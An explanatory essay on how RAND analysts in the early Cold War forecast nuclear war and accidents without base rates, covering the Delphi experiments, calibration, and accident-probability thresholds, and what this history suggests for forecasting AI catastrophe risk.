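# What Early Cold War Forecasts of Nuclear Catastrophe Teach About Forecasting AI Risk

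## Why was there no track record to forecast from?

The RAND Corporation is an American research organisation that grew out of the military science of the Second World War. From the late 1940s to the 1960s, its analysts and officials in Washington tried to forecast things that had never happened. They asked how likely a war between two nuclear powers was, how a country would fare after an atomic attack, and when new weapons or machines would arrive. Historians can now check many of their answers. The episode also interests people who estimate the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, because they too have no earlier cases to count.

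RAND began as a group inside the Douglas Aircraft Company in Santa Monica, California. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who worked there from 1954 to 1956, writes in *Studies in 20th Century Philosophy* (2005) that its purpose was to keep wartime scientific expertise available to the Air Force. In 1948 it became an independent non-profit corporation with starting capital from the Ford Foundation, though *In fremden Territorien* (Dayé, 2014) notes that the Air Force kept paying most of its bills. RAND's staff was unusual for a military contractor. John Williams, who ran the Mathematics Division, liked to hire able people and leave them alone, and those hired included several logicians. One was Olaf Helmer, a Berliner with two doctorates who joined in 1946 and had staff card number 5.

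### What the Air Force wanted to know

The Air Force had to make choices that depended on forecasts, including what to target and where to base its bombers. In 1951 Helmer and a colleague, Norman Dalkey, asked seven specialists to imagine a war with the Soviet Union breaking out in July 1953, in which the enemy dropped 20-kiloton atomic bombs on American industry for a month. They asked how many bombs would have to reach their targets for an even chance of holding munitions output, over two years, to a quarter of its normal level. A long series of RAND studies under Albert Wohlstetter, another of the logicians, examined whether American aircraft could survive a surprise attack on their bases.

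Rescher did similar work himself. With the logician Frederick Thompson and the economist Frederick Moore, he tried to estimate the human and economic damage from an all-out Soviet attack. As Rescher remembers the result, the economy could recover from the physical damage within a couple of years, but about a fifth of the population would be dead, most of them from radioactive fallout. The case for building shelters depended on estimates like this, because a cellar with a thick roof is quite good protection against fallout a hundred miles away but poor protection near an exploding bomb. President Truman's decision in 1950 to pursue the hydrogen bomb also rested partly on a guess about what Soviet physicists would manage to build.

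Forecasters had little past evidence to work from. By one account, Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale, read about Hiroshima in the newspaper and told his wife that the bomb had put all his own work out of date. Dayé (2020), who retells the story in *Experts, Social Scientists, and Techniques of Prognosis in Cold War America*, adds that forecasting was harder because each side hid what it had and tried to make the other assume the worst. Statistical extrapolation, which means carrying a past trend forward, was the obvious scientific tool, but the new civilian experts thought it inadequate because they had few data and believed that one decision or invention could throw a whole society off its previous path.

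### Base rates, and why 1945 did not supply one

Early Cold War forecasters lacked the kind of record that a fire insurer has. Suppose an insurer covers 50,000 brick houses of similar age and size, and 150 of them burned down last year. These houses are a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the next one that the frequency of an event among them can serve as its probability in the next case. That frequency, here 3 in 1,000, is the base rate. If a house in this class is worth $300,000, the insurer should expect to lose about $900 a year on it and can set a premium accordingly.

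At the end of the year, the insurer knows whether each house burned, so it can check the calibration of its forecasts, which is how closely the probabilities it stated match how often the events happened. Among houses to which it gave a 10 per cent chance of a claim, about one in ten should have had one. If three in ten did, the insurer's probabilities are too low, and it can raise them before the next round of forecasts.

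Choosing the class still takes judgement. A thatched farmhouse with a wood stove is a farmhouse, a thatched house and a house with a wood stove, and each of those classes has its own fire rate. Houses in a narrower class are more like the one being insured, but there are fewer of them. Insurers can accept this trade-off because even their narrow classes contain hundreds or thousands of houses.

The reference class for nuclear attack contained only two cases, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which are too few to estimate any rate reliably. They were evidence of what an atomic bomb does to a city, but not of how often two nuclear powers go to war, since there was only one nuclear power in August 1945.

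The years that followed did not help much either. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so by the autumn of 1955 both sides had had the weapon for six years without using it. Suppose that the chance of war was the same every year and independent from one year to the next. If that chance was *p*, the probability of six peaceful years in a row was (1 − *p*)⁶. That is about 89 per cent if *p* was 2 per cent, 53 per cent if *p* was 10 per cent, and 12 per cent if *p* was 30 per cent. Six peaceful years were therefore compatible with nuclear war being a remote danger and with it being likely within a few years.

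A forecaster could have used a wider class, such as wars between great powers. Two world wars in the forty-five years to 1945 give a rate of between 4 and 5 per cent a year. But using this rate for the Cold War meant assuming that the bomb had not changed how readily great powers fight, while the theory of deterrence held that it had changed this enormously. Choosing this class therefore meant taking a side in that dispute, as did starting the count in 1949.

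The two bombings were more useful as evidence about effects, though they too soon became a poor guide. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of roughly 15,000 tons of TNT, and the hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in the Pacific in March 1954 had about a thousand times that. The 1945 bombs burst high in the air and left little fallout nearby, whereas the 1954 explosion spread dangerous fallout over thousands of square miles. Tests gave physicists more data on blast and radiation, but not on how a society copes with an attack. Hiroshima could get doctors and food from undamaged towns around it, and Japan surrendered within days. No one had observed the different situation of a country that lost a hundred cities in an afternoon.

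### Helmer and Rescher's case for the expert

Nuclear catastrophe had no track record, but forecasters could perhaps build one of their own. Helmer had this idea almost as soon as RAND existed. *An Experiment in Estimation* (1947, catalogued by RAND under his older surname, Helmer-Hirschberg) proposed testing how reliably the available staff could predict, with two further trials on the effects of group size and extra information.

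Helmer and Rescher worked out the philosophical defence later, in 1954 and 1955, and published it in the journal *Management Science* as Helmer and Rescher (1959), *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*. They argued against a view of science that both had absorbed from their teachers. Hempel (1962), *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, gives the standard statement of this view, in which explaining or predicting something means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. An astronomer who knows the laws of motion and today's positions of the sun, earth and moon can deduce the next eclipse, and the same deduction, made afterwards, explains why it occurred. Carl Hempel had been Rescher's principal teacher and was an old friend of Helmer's.

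No forecast of nuclear war could meet Hempel's standard, because there are no laws of war from which to deduce one. Helmer and Rescher replied that much respectable knowledge fails the same test. RAND's 1960 reissue of their paper lists engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences among the inexact sciences. Practitioners in these fields rely on what Helmer and Rescher called quasi-laws, loose generalisations that usually hold. An example would be that a bombed factory gets some of its production going again within months. A factory that never reopened would not refute this, provided someone could identify what made it exceptional, such as a machine that nobody could replace. But one cannot strictly deduce from the quasi-law what will happen to the next factory, because that factory may be exceptional too.

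In the exact sciences, prediction and explanation have the same logical form, as the eclipse shows. Helmer and Rescher argue that in the inexact sciences, prediction is less demanding. An explanation must leave no reasonable doubt about why something happened, while a prediction only needs to make one outcome more credible than the alternatives. This lower standard suits people who have to act before the science is settled. A general choosing targets, for example, has to rely on some view of how industry recovers, even if no one has found a law of industrial recovery.

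If strict deduction is neither available nor necessary, Helmer and Rescher think forecasters must use background knowledge to get from loose generalisations to a particular case. Much of this knowledge could never be written down in full. Forecasters use it to see which quasi-laws apply, notice when a case may be an exception, and weigh conflicting considerations. In the 1951 bombing study, for example, panel members estimating how many bombs would cripple American munitions production had to consider how much electric power the grid could reroute when a plant went down, and what the steel mills were producing. The panel had no formula for combining these considerations, so its members used their experience to arrive at a rough number.

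The last step, on which all the others depend, is deciding whether to believe an expert whose reasoning stays partly hidden. Helmer and Rescher proposed treating the expert as an instrument. A nurse can use a thermometer without knowing any physics, because someone has checked thermometers against known temperatures. Similarly, one can judge an expert's probabilities by how they turn out, without knowing how the expert arrived at them. Helmer and Rescher suggested two measures. The first is how often, among several possible outcomes, the one to which the expert gave the highest probability occurred. The second, in effect calibration, is whether things to which the expert gave a probability of 70 per cent happened about 70 per cent of the time. They added that an expert has to do better than a layman would on the same questions, because in a place where the weather hardly changes, anybody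 can forecast well by saying that tomorrow will be like today.

This argument rightly rejects the idea that a field without laws has no room for rational forecasts, and it replaces deference to reputation with a test that an expert could fail. But each measure needs outcomes, as do the scoring rules that RAND researchers studied later. Brown (1970), in *Probabilistic Forecasts and Reproducing Scoring Systems*, looked for rewards that would lead experts to give their best probabilities. One simple rule of this type gives a forecaster who states the probability *r* a penalty of (*r* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*², which is smallest when *r* equals *p*, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. Without an outcome, however, the penalty cannot be computed,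 and the rule cannot distinguish an honest expert from a careless one or a fool.

Only some of RAND's questions produced forecasts that could be checked. In January 1948, a questionnaire asked participants to predict the April value of a cost-of-living index, and within twenty weeks the researchers could see who had come close. The 1951 bombing question still has no answer because the war it described never took place. Forecasts about ordinary politics can also take years to check. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to rate the chances of events such as a government losing its majority, and Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, notes that the project ran for almost twenty years because Tetlock had to wait for the outcomes.

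Cooke and Goossens, who reviewed a large collection of expert studies at Delft, describe one way around this, which is to ask specialists about quantities in their own field whose true values are known, alongside the unknown ones that matter. This is reasonable when the known and unknown quantities are similar. An engineer who is good at estimating the failure rates of familiar valves deserves some attention when estimating the rate for an unfamiliar one. But steel output and Soviet intentions are much less alike. An economist's perfect record on steel output is no evidence of skill at judging Soviet intentions, and nobody had a record of judging those intentions that included a nuclear war. The reference class problem therefore applies to forecasters too, since someone must decide which of a person's past successes are similar enough to the present question to count.

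By 1967 RAND had tried out Delphi, its procedure of repeated anonymous questionnaires, both on questions whose answers the researchers could check and on questions whose answers they could not. Dalkey (1967) reports in *Delphi* that the middle estimate moved towards the truth more often than not on the questions they could check. For the others, he writes, "all we can say is that opinions do converge during the exercise."

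Dayé finds it ironic that decision-makers asked experts for a way to know the future and the experts recommended asking experts. This is a little unfair to Helmer and Rescher, who saw that an expert's authority needed independent support and proposed to find it in the expert's record of past predictions. That test would work for forecasts of steel prices or next month's weather, but there had been no thermonuclear wars on which to test an expert, so a general had to rely on the expert's word.

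A catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence presents the same difficulty. It has no base rate, and nobody will be able to score forecasts of it in time to use the scores. In *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude from their review of the research that experts often make invalid probability judgements when they lack relevant background data or feedback on outcomes. Forecasters of AI catastrophe lack both for the event itself, even if they have a good record on nearer questions.

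## How did RAND turn expert opinion into numbers?

Helmer and Rescher wanted to judge experts by how their predictions turned out. Some of their RAND colleagues had already tried this with near-term events. For *The Prediction of Social and Technological Events* (1950), Abraham Kaplan, A. L. Skogstad and Meyer Girshick had 26 people forecast 152 events. The better-informed half got 56 per cent right and the other half 50 per cent.

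Six percentage points is about nine events out of 152, so more knowledgeable forecasters predicted only slightly better. In *The Delphi Method*, a look back at RAND's early studies, Dalkey (1969) describes the influence of background knowledge, measured by a standard achievement test, as small but significant. The precision and definiteness of a forecaster's predictions also gave some indication of how likely they were to be right. But both effects mostly disappeared when the researchers combined individual estimates into group predictions. This was discouraging for anyone hoping to find the few forecasters the Air Force could trust. It made more sense to ask several people and work on how to combine their answers, as Dalkey and Helmer did in the 1951 exercise on bombing American munitions plants.

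### Seven experts and five questionnaires

Each of the seven panel members took the role of a Soviet planner, choosing which American industries to attack and estimating how many 20-kiloton bombs the attack would take. Borchers's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* lists the panel as four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Including four economists made sense because much of the question was about how industries depend on one another and how fast they recover.

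Bernice Brown, who worked on the method at RAND, describes the procedure in *Delphi Process* (1968). The experts answered five questionnaires, about a week apart, instead of debating the question as a committee. After the first questionnaire, the researchers interviewed each expert, who had to explain the reasoning behind the estimate and break the total down by industry. They interviewed the experts again after the third to clear up ambiguities. Between questionnaires, the researchers decided what each expert learned about the others' views, which *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) calls "controlled opinion feedback". RAND kept the study secret for about ten years and released an abridged version in 1962.

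On the first questionnaire, the answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. By the last, according to Borchers, they ranged from 167 to 360. The gap between the highest and lowest answers shrank by 96 per cent, from 4,950 bombs to 193, but this exaggerates the change because the expert who said 5,000 accounts for most of the original gap. Ratios are a better measure, since an expert who says 50 when the truth is 100 is as far off, in proportion, as one who says 200. The highest answer was 100 times the lowest at first and a little over twice the lowest at the end. On a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios are equal distances, the spread fell from log₁₀(5,000/50) = 2 to log₁₀(360/167) = 0.33, or by about five sixths.

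Accounts of the last round differ slightly. Brown puts the final ratio at about 3 to 1, which would mean the panel's spread shrank by three quarters. Borchers gives the highest answer as 367 in one place, but this makes almost no difference. On any of these figures, the seven panelists had disagreed enormously and came to agree fairly closely.

The experts' estimates converged more than their reasons did. Brown reports that their choices of targets remained quite distinct, and that steel was the only industry on everybody's list. The number of bombs an attacker needs depends on the targets, so two experts could give the same number for different attacks. One might estimate that 250 bombs would cripple munitions production if aimed at steel and electric power, and another that 250 would do it if aimed at steel and explosives plants. Either estimate could be wrong without the other being wrong.

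No one could check whether the panel had moved towards the truth. If the right answer was 1,000 bombs, it lay inside the range of the first answers and outside the range of the last, so the exercise would have left the Air Force worse informed and more confident. If the right answer was 250, the exercise worked very well. What the researchers saw was consistent with both. Even a war in 1953 would have settled little, because the question asked how many bombs would give an even chance of holding down production. If 250 bombs had fallen and production had dropped to 30 per cent of normal instead of 25, that failure would not have shown whether 250 bombs gave a 50 per cent chance of success or a 20 per cent one.

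Dalkey and Helmer wrote that they aimed to obtain the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. In Dalkey's later work, reliability means only that two equally competent groups would give similar answers to the same questions. He tested this by drawing pairs of groups at random from a pool of answers, and found that larger groups' answers matched better. Reliability in this sense is useful because a bombing estimate shouldn't depend on which experts happened to be available. But if economists in general underestimate how fast factories can improvise, two panels of economists will make the same mistake and still agree with each other.

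### The procedure called Delphi

RAND's method of questionnaires with feedback became known as Delphi, after the Greek oracle. Dalkey thought the name somewhat misleading, because he saw little oracular about the method. He gives it three features, each meant to correct a fault of committees. Answers are anonymous, because committees listen most to whoever talks most, and how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. The organisers control the feedback, because much of what people say in meetings concerns their own interests or the group's rather than the problem. The group's answer is a statistic, usually the median (the panel's middle answer), so nobody has to give in and every member's opinion counts towards the result.

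Brown illustrates a full Delphi exercise with a question from Helmer's long-range forecasting study, which asked a panel in 1964 to estimate the world's population in 2000. In the first round, each expert writes down a number and rates their own competence on the question from 1 to 4. The organisers calculate the median and the interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the answers. In the second round, they send these figures to the experts, who may change their estimates and must explain the basis for them. Experts with low estimates cited the spread of birth control and deaths from war and disease, while those with high estimates cited medical advances and better farming.

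The third questionnaire contains the new median and interquartile range and a summary of the reasons, and the experts criticise the arguments they find unconvincing. In the fourth, they see the counter-arguments and give a final number. The median of these is the group's answer. Dalkey (1968) notes in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that most of the narrowing in the spread of answers usually happens between the first and second rounds, before the experts have seen anyone's reasons.

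Dalkey's case for the median rests almost entirely on arithmetic. Suppose five experts answer 100, 200, 300, 400 and 900. If the truth is below 300, the median is closer to it than 400 and 900 are, and if the truth is above 300, the median is closer than 100 and 200 are. So whatever the truth is, the median does at least as well as half the panel. Anyone who cannot tell which expert is best therefore does no worse, on average, by taking the median than by picking an expert at random. Dalkey rightly calls this a very weak statement. A group has at least as much information as any one member, but also at least as much misinformation, and if all five experts have relied on the same mistaken report, the median will be mistaken too.

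He was also frank about why people liked the method. It was quick, participants enjoyed it, and they accepted its results more readily than those of a meeting. He wrote that its systematic procedures lend "an air of objectivity to the outcomes that may or may not be spurious". To test whether that objectivity was spurious, the researchers had to use questions whose answers they could look up.

### Telephones in Africa

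In an early attempt in 1964, RAND staff answered twenty almanac-style questions. One group went through four questionnaires with feedback, while a control group answered twice without it. The group with feedback reached a sharper consensus, but its second answers were no more accurate than the control group's. Thinking again had also brought the control group's answers closer together.

Four years later, Dalkey and his colleagues ran a much larger series of experiments. They paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965 and how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. Groups of 11 to 30 usually answered twenty questions per session. The students did not know the answers, but they knew relevant facts, such as roughly how many people lived in Africa and how poor most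 of them were. Dalkey thought experts giving opinions were in a similar position.

The first answers to the same question often varied by a factor of 10,000, so Dalkey measured error on a logarithmic scale. A group's error on a question was the absolute value of ln(*M*/*T*), where *M* is the group's median answer and *T* the true answer. A median equal to the true answer scores 0, and one that is double or half the true answer scores 0.69.

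After one round of feedback, the median became more accurate on 89 questions, stayed the same on 80 and became less accurate on 51. When the median changed, it improved 64 per cent of the time, an imbalance that would arise by chance less than once in a hundred tries. This was RAND's best evidence that Delphi improved a group's answers, but the improvement was small. *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (Dalkey and Brown, 1971) reports that the average error of the 1968 control groups, which received the standard feedback, fell from 1.04 to 1.00. This means a typical group went from being wrong by a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 2.7.

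Dalkey also tested whether people improved because of the feedback or just because they were answering a second time. In one test, a group answered again after 24 hours without seeing the results, and its median improved on nine questions and got worse on nine. Another group, answering again after half an hour, improved on four and got worse on seven. Dalkey wrote that the same groups showed definite improvement once they received feedback. His figures support this for the half-hour group, which improved on nine questions and got worse on five, but the 24-hour group improved on six and got worse on six.

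#### Why feedback helped

If every student had simply moved to the median, the median would have stayed the same, so that alone could not have improved the group's answer. Dalkey divided each group into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts' first answers tended to be more accurate. Suppose the truth is 100, two holdouts say 120 and two swingers say 300, for an average of 210. If the swingers see the average and move halfway towards it, to 255, the new average is 187.5. The group's answer has improved only because the less accurate members changed theirs.

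But the same arithmetic makes the group worse if the truth is 300. So the mechanism works only if the people who stand firm generally know more than those who move. This is plausible for a question about telephones in Africa, since a student who has read about the subject has a reason to keep the same answer. On the 1951 panel, an expert might have stood firm out of knowledge, out of stubbornness, or because the first answer was already near the middle, and no one could tell which. Dalkey also found that the holdouts clustered around the median, so being in the middle was itself a reason not to move.

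This mechanism explained only part of the improvement. When Dalkey compared students whose answers were equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their answers more, as though reconsidering led them to use knowledge they had not used the first time. He described two pulls on each student, one towards the median and a much weaker one towards the true answer.

Because respondents moved so strongly toward the median, the spread of their answers shrank much faster than the error did. Before any feedback, the average error of the groups rose steadily with the spread of their answers, so close agreement was a useful sign of accuracy. After feedback, the same level of agreement came with a larger error. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. This matters for the bombing exercise, where the researchers saw the answers converge but had no way to measure the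 error.

Another of his tests suggests that the spread of a panel's answers understates its members' uncertainty even before the answers begin to converge. Instead of a single number, he asked some students for three figures, which they thought the true answer had a 25, 50 and 75 per cent chance of falling below. When he combined these ranges into one distribution for the group, it was on average three times as wide as the distribution of single answers. A panel whose best guesses run from 167 to 360 may therefore include people who would not be surprised by 100 or by 600.

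#### Meetings, self-ratings and reasons

Delphi did somewhat better than ordinary meetings when the two were compared. Ten graduate students working at RAND for the summer formed two groups of five, and each group answered half of twenty questions by anonymous questionnaire and half by discussion. In the discussions, the students had to list what they knew, estimate the answer in several ways and then try to agree. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer on 13 questions and the discussions on 7. If the two methods were equally accurate, the questionnaires would still do better on at least 13 of the 20 questions about 13 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence, and Dalkey says the result was not significant on its own.

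In a second experiment, 23 people answered individually, received feedback, and then talked in groups of two or three. The feedback improved eight medians and worsened four, and the discussion improved nine and worsened eight.

The most striking result came from outside RAND. Robert Campbell, a doctoral student at the University of California, randomly split two business forecasting seminars and had all the students forecast 16 economic indices for the first quarter of 1966. Half used Delphi for six weeks. The rest used any methods they liked and could talk to one another. Delphi was more accurate on 13 indices and the usual methods on 2. When Campbell then let the Delphi groups meet and discuss four or five of the indices, most of their forecasts got worse. Discussion helped the other students, though, so meetings were not always harmful. Dalkey concluded only that discussion had shown no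 advantage over taking the median, and he wanted more experiments.

RAND researchers had hoped to use people's ratings of their own knowledge to identify the real experts in a group. Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg (1964), in *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts*, had already computed a consensus that took these self-ratings into account. In Dalkey's experiments, the subgroup of students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable was never more accurate than the whole group. The correlation between a person's confidence and accuracy was positive but varied by group, from 0.07 to 0.65.

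Yet a group's average self-rating on a question did indicate how far off the group would be. When students rated themselves highly on average and their answers agreed closely, the typical median was wrong by about 15 per cent. When they rated themselves as highly but their answers were widely scattered, it was wrong by a factor of about 4.8. So a group has some idea of which questions are hard, even though its members cannot reliably say whether they are better than their neighbours. Dalkey considered this one of his most important results, because it offered a way to attach an accuracy score to an opinion. But he had needed hundreds of questions with known answers to turn ratings into expected errors. No questions about nuclear war had been resolved, so there was no way to work out how large an error a self-rating of 4 implied on that subject.

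The most damaging result for the original idea of Delphi was that exchanging reasons did not make groups more accurate. Helmer and Rescher had expected experts who saw one another's arguments to take account of things they had overlooked. In Dalkey's first comparison with meetings, the questionnaire groups exchanged reasons, and their answers were most accurate in the second round and then got worse. He then tested the written exchange of reasons against a control group and found that it did not improve accuracy.

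Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, added one relevant fact to the usual feedback and found a significant gain in accuracy. In one set of groups that received such a fact, the average error fell from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of about 2.2 (1.28 to 0.81 on a natural log scale), a far larger gain than the few per cent from feedback of opinions alone. A researcher can look up a relevant fact for a group estimating the number of telephones, but many of the facts that would have most helped a group estimating the effects of a hundred atomic bombs on American industry did not exist.

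### From the almanac to the future

Almanac questions differ from forecasts in that somebody already knows the answer. To test how much this matters, Dalkey and Brown asked 151 students in May 1969 to forecast events of the following weeks and months, then waited for the outcomes. The questions included how long the first astronaut on the moon would stay outside the landing craft, how many aircraft hijackers would go to Cuba over the summer, and how many Soviet soldiers would be in Czechoslovakia on 1 September.

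The results looked much like those for almanac questions. The table counts how often the group's median became more or less accurate from one attempt to the next in each test. For the forecasts, it counts each group's answer to each question separately.

| Test | More accurate | Unchanged | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almanac questions, feedback of the group's answers | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| Almanac questions, discussion after feedback | 9 | 3 | 8 |
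| Almanac questions, second try a day later without feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Almanac questions, second try half an hour later without feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Short-range forecasts, feedback of the group's answers | 45 | 69 | 14 |

When feedback moved the median forecast, the median became more accurate about three times in four, a better rate than for almanac questions. Agreement and high self-ratings were also better signs of accuracy than they had been for almanac questions. But the students again converged too much. On 29 of the 32 forecasts that Dalkey and Brown could score, the error grew relative to the spread of the answers, typically by a factor of 1.8.

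This experiment is good evidence that the method still works when the answer is not yet known. But the forecasts covered six months at most, and many concerned things that happen in similar numbers every year, such as road deaths over a holiday weekend, so anyone who roughly remembered last year's figure could make a good estimate. The groups did worse on some questions closer to RAND's work. Their first medians for the number of Soviet troops in Czechoslovakia, which Soviet forces had invaded the year before, were typically wrong by a factor of four. The participants were students, not specialists on the Soviet army, so this shows little about how a RAND panel would have done.

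Dalkey and Brown could not always check even forecasts this simple. They dropped eight of their forty questions because the answer was too hard to get or because the question, as worded, had no meaningful answer in the published statistics. One asked how many Israeli aircraft would be lost in incidents over four months. A question about whether a country has recovered from a nuclear attack would be much harder to word well, and a researcher who asked it might never find out that the wording was bad.

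Dalkey knew that his students and questions did not quite match the cases that mattered. One of his tests suggested that people estimate best with 30 to 60 seconds per question. He warned that this did not show how much time is best for a more complex estimate, such as when a new technology will arrive. In another test, humanities students made better estimates than hard-science students, the opposite of what the researchers expected. He took this as a further sign that methods suited to well-confirmed knowledge may not suit opinion.

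Dalkey sorted the information decision-makers receive into knowledge, which has a great deal of evidence behind it, speculation, which has little or none, and opinion, which lies between them. His experiments dealt with opinion, since the students had some basis for their guesses. Parts of the 1951 question also called for opinion, because economists at the time knew a good deal about how American factories depended on steel. Predictions of how managers and workers would behave during a month of atomic attacks on their cities were probably speculation. Dalkey thought some of his results applied to speculation too, but he found it hard to say how useful "refined speculation" would be to a decision-maker.

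Many organisations adopted Delphi before anyone had settled these doubts. Dalkey guessed in 1969 that well over a hundred Delphi studies were complete, in progress or planned, mainly in companies that wanted to forecast new technology. Linstone and Turoff thought in *The Delphi Method* (1975) that the number might have passed a thousand by 1974. Much of this interest came from the 1964 forecasting study, whose panels had looked up to fifty years ahead, a hundred times as far as the students' longest forecast. Harold Sackman, another RAND researcher, soon used Dalkey's experiments in his case against the method.

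## How were probabilities put on a nuclear accident or a nuclear war?

Between 1955 and 1958, the US Army, a military weapons office in New Mexico and RAND each approached the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion differently, and none of them reached a number that anyone could check. An accident had looked easier to forecast than a Soviet decision to go to war, because engineers can test a bomb's switches and batteries thousands of times.

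### A limit borrowed from floods and earthquakes

In 1955 the Army's Office of Special Weapons Development asked how many accidental nuclear explosions the United States could tolerate. It gave each major American catastrophe of the previous fifty years an equivalent yield, the size of nuclear explosion that would have done similar harm to people and property. It then plotted how often disasters of each size had happened. The country had survived these disasters, so the Army inferred that it could survive nuclear accidents at a similar rate.

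The Army's study seems to be lost. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, looked for a copy and appealed for one through the Federation of American Scientists. The study's figures survive in the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957), where a "premature" is a detonation before the intended time. The Project was a joint military body with an office at Sandia Base in Albuquerque. The Sandia Corporation, which engineered the bombs' electrical systems, supplied only some of the estimates in the paper, though people often call it the Sandia report.

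In peacetime the Army would accept one accidental explosion of more than 10 megatons (10 million tons of TNT) every 100,000 years, and one of 1 to 10 kilotons every 125 years. Later writers have described these as limits for "a hydrogen bomb" and "an atomic bomb". That is slightly misleading, because explosions of 1 to 10 megatons, which only hydrogen bombs can produce, had a looser limit of one every 20,000 years. The figures are risk thresholds, meaning probabilities of harm above which an activity counts as unacceptable, not forecasts of how often bombs would go off. The idea of risk thresholds has since returned in AI policy.

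The figure for the largest bombs is based on the least data. The Army set its peacetime limits at about a tenth of the actual rate of disasters of the same size. This implies that disasters equivalent to 1 to 10 kilotons happened about four times in fifty years, which could be counted. It also implies that disasters equivalent to more than 10 megatons happen once in 10,000 years, a rate that no fifty-year record can show. The Army presumably extended its curve far beyond the largest disaster on its list.

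In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, Hellman also works backwards from this figure. He assumes that the Army wanted nuclear accidents to kill no more Americans on average than natural disasters do, about 500 a year. A limit of 1 in 100,000 then implies 50 million deaths from a single explosion, which leads Hellman to suspect sloppy work. But his calculation leaves out the factor of ten between real disasters and the peacetime limits. Including it lowers the implied toll to 5 million, which is conceivable for a very large bomb near a very large city.

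The Project's analysts had their own doubts about the comparison. They noted that people treat floods and tornadoes as tragic but unavoidable, whereas the public would probably blame the military and the scientists for a nuclear accident. Unlike a tornado, an accident might also look like an enemy attack and provoke retaliation. A war that starts this way is an omitted mechanism, a causal process that a forecast leaves out. Adding more floods to the comparison would not have accounted for it. Later analysts mostly left it out too. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) found that few assessments explored in detail how an accident during a crisis could lead to war.

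Together, the Army's limits for all six ranges of yield allowed 0.06 accidental explosions a year, or about one every 17 years, most of them smaller than a kiloton. The analysts calculated that ten years at the limit for these smallest weapons would leave only a 60 per cent chance of no accident. They thought this too low and tightened the limit.

### Counting component failures

A weapon designer needs a limit for each bomb, so the Project's analysts multiplied the accepted number of accidents per year for the whole country by a bomb's service life and divided by the number of bombs. With a thousand bombs of over 10 megatons, each in service for ten years, this gives 0.00001 × 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10 million per bomb. The analysts recommended the same 1 in 10 million as the goal for every nuclear weapon over its lifetime, counting all causes of accident. If that made a weapon militarily unusable,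 they would accept 1 in 50,000, which is 200 times the risk, for the larger weapons when in a ready condition, such as on board a bomber.

No one could test millions of bombs to see if they met the goal, so the Sandia Corporation estimated the chance of an accidental detonation from failure statistics for components, the layout of each circuit and some intuition. Suppose a bomb can fire by accident only if three independent switches fail, and each fails once in 500 trials. The chance that all three fail is 1 in 500³, or 1 in 125 million. No other agency produced comparable estimates, so people generally quoted Sandia's as the probability that a particular bomb would go off by accident.

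The 1957 analysts objected that these estimates covered only random component failures and left out human error, which they thought was a much bigger danger. In a training exercise in the early 1950s, for example, a technician testing a practice warhead got an alarming reading and pulled out the arming plug to make the warhead safe, which fired the detonators. With a real warhead, the conventional explosive would have killed the crew. No component had failed at random, and the technician had acted sensibly, but the circuit contained a path that its designers had not noticed.

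The analysts accounted for human error with what they called "educated guesses". They assumed it would cause about ten times as many premature detonations as component failure, so they set the goal for components at 1 in 100 million. In an appendix they admitted that nobody could yet estimate the probability of human error, even roughly. If human error were a thousand times as likely as component failure instead of ten, a bomb that exactly met the component goal would have a total risk of about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the overall goal.

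They were more confident about fire. They expected heat to melt the safety fuses before it could activate the batteries, and they considered accidents in storage and handling the easiest to design against. Sandia's engineers later found this too optimistic. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains on the blog Nuclear Secrecy that a fire could melt the solder in a bomb's circuits and connect the batteries to the firing switch, which was quite plausible in some weapons. The engineers of the 1950s had good data on how often a switch failed in normal use, but not on how it would behave in a burning aircraft.

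### What RAND made of a clean record

RAND's main study of the problem covered deliberate misuse as well as accidents. Its author, Fred Iklé, quoted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, recalled that American nuclear weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that one person with access to a weapon could sometimes have set it off alone. Statistics on component failures don't help estimate the risk of deliberate misuse, because every part may work perfectly.

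Analysts did have a run of years in which no such event had happened. According to the history of statistics quoted in *A History of Bayes' Theorem*, RAND used Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to assess the likelihood of a nuclear accident. The statistician Albert Madansky worked at RAND on the risk of unauthorised explosions.

Simple counting would put the chance of an accident at zero after *n* operations without one, yet nobody thinks accidents are impossible. Bayes' rule instead starts from an assumption about the chance of an accident per operation, then gives less weight to high values, since they would probably have caused an accident by now. In the simplest version, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start, the probability that the next *m* operations are all safe is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). This is about one half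 if there are as many future operations as past ones, and about 1 in 11 if there are ten times as many.

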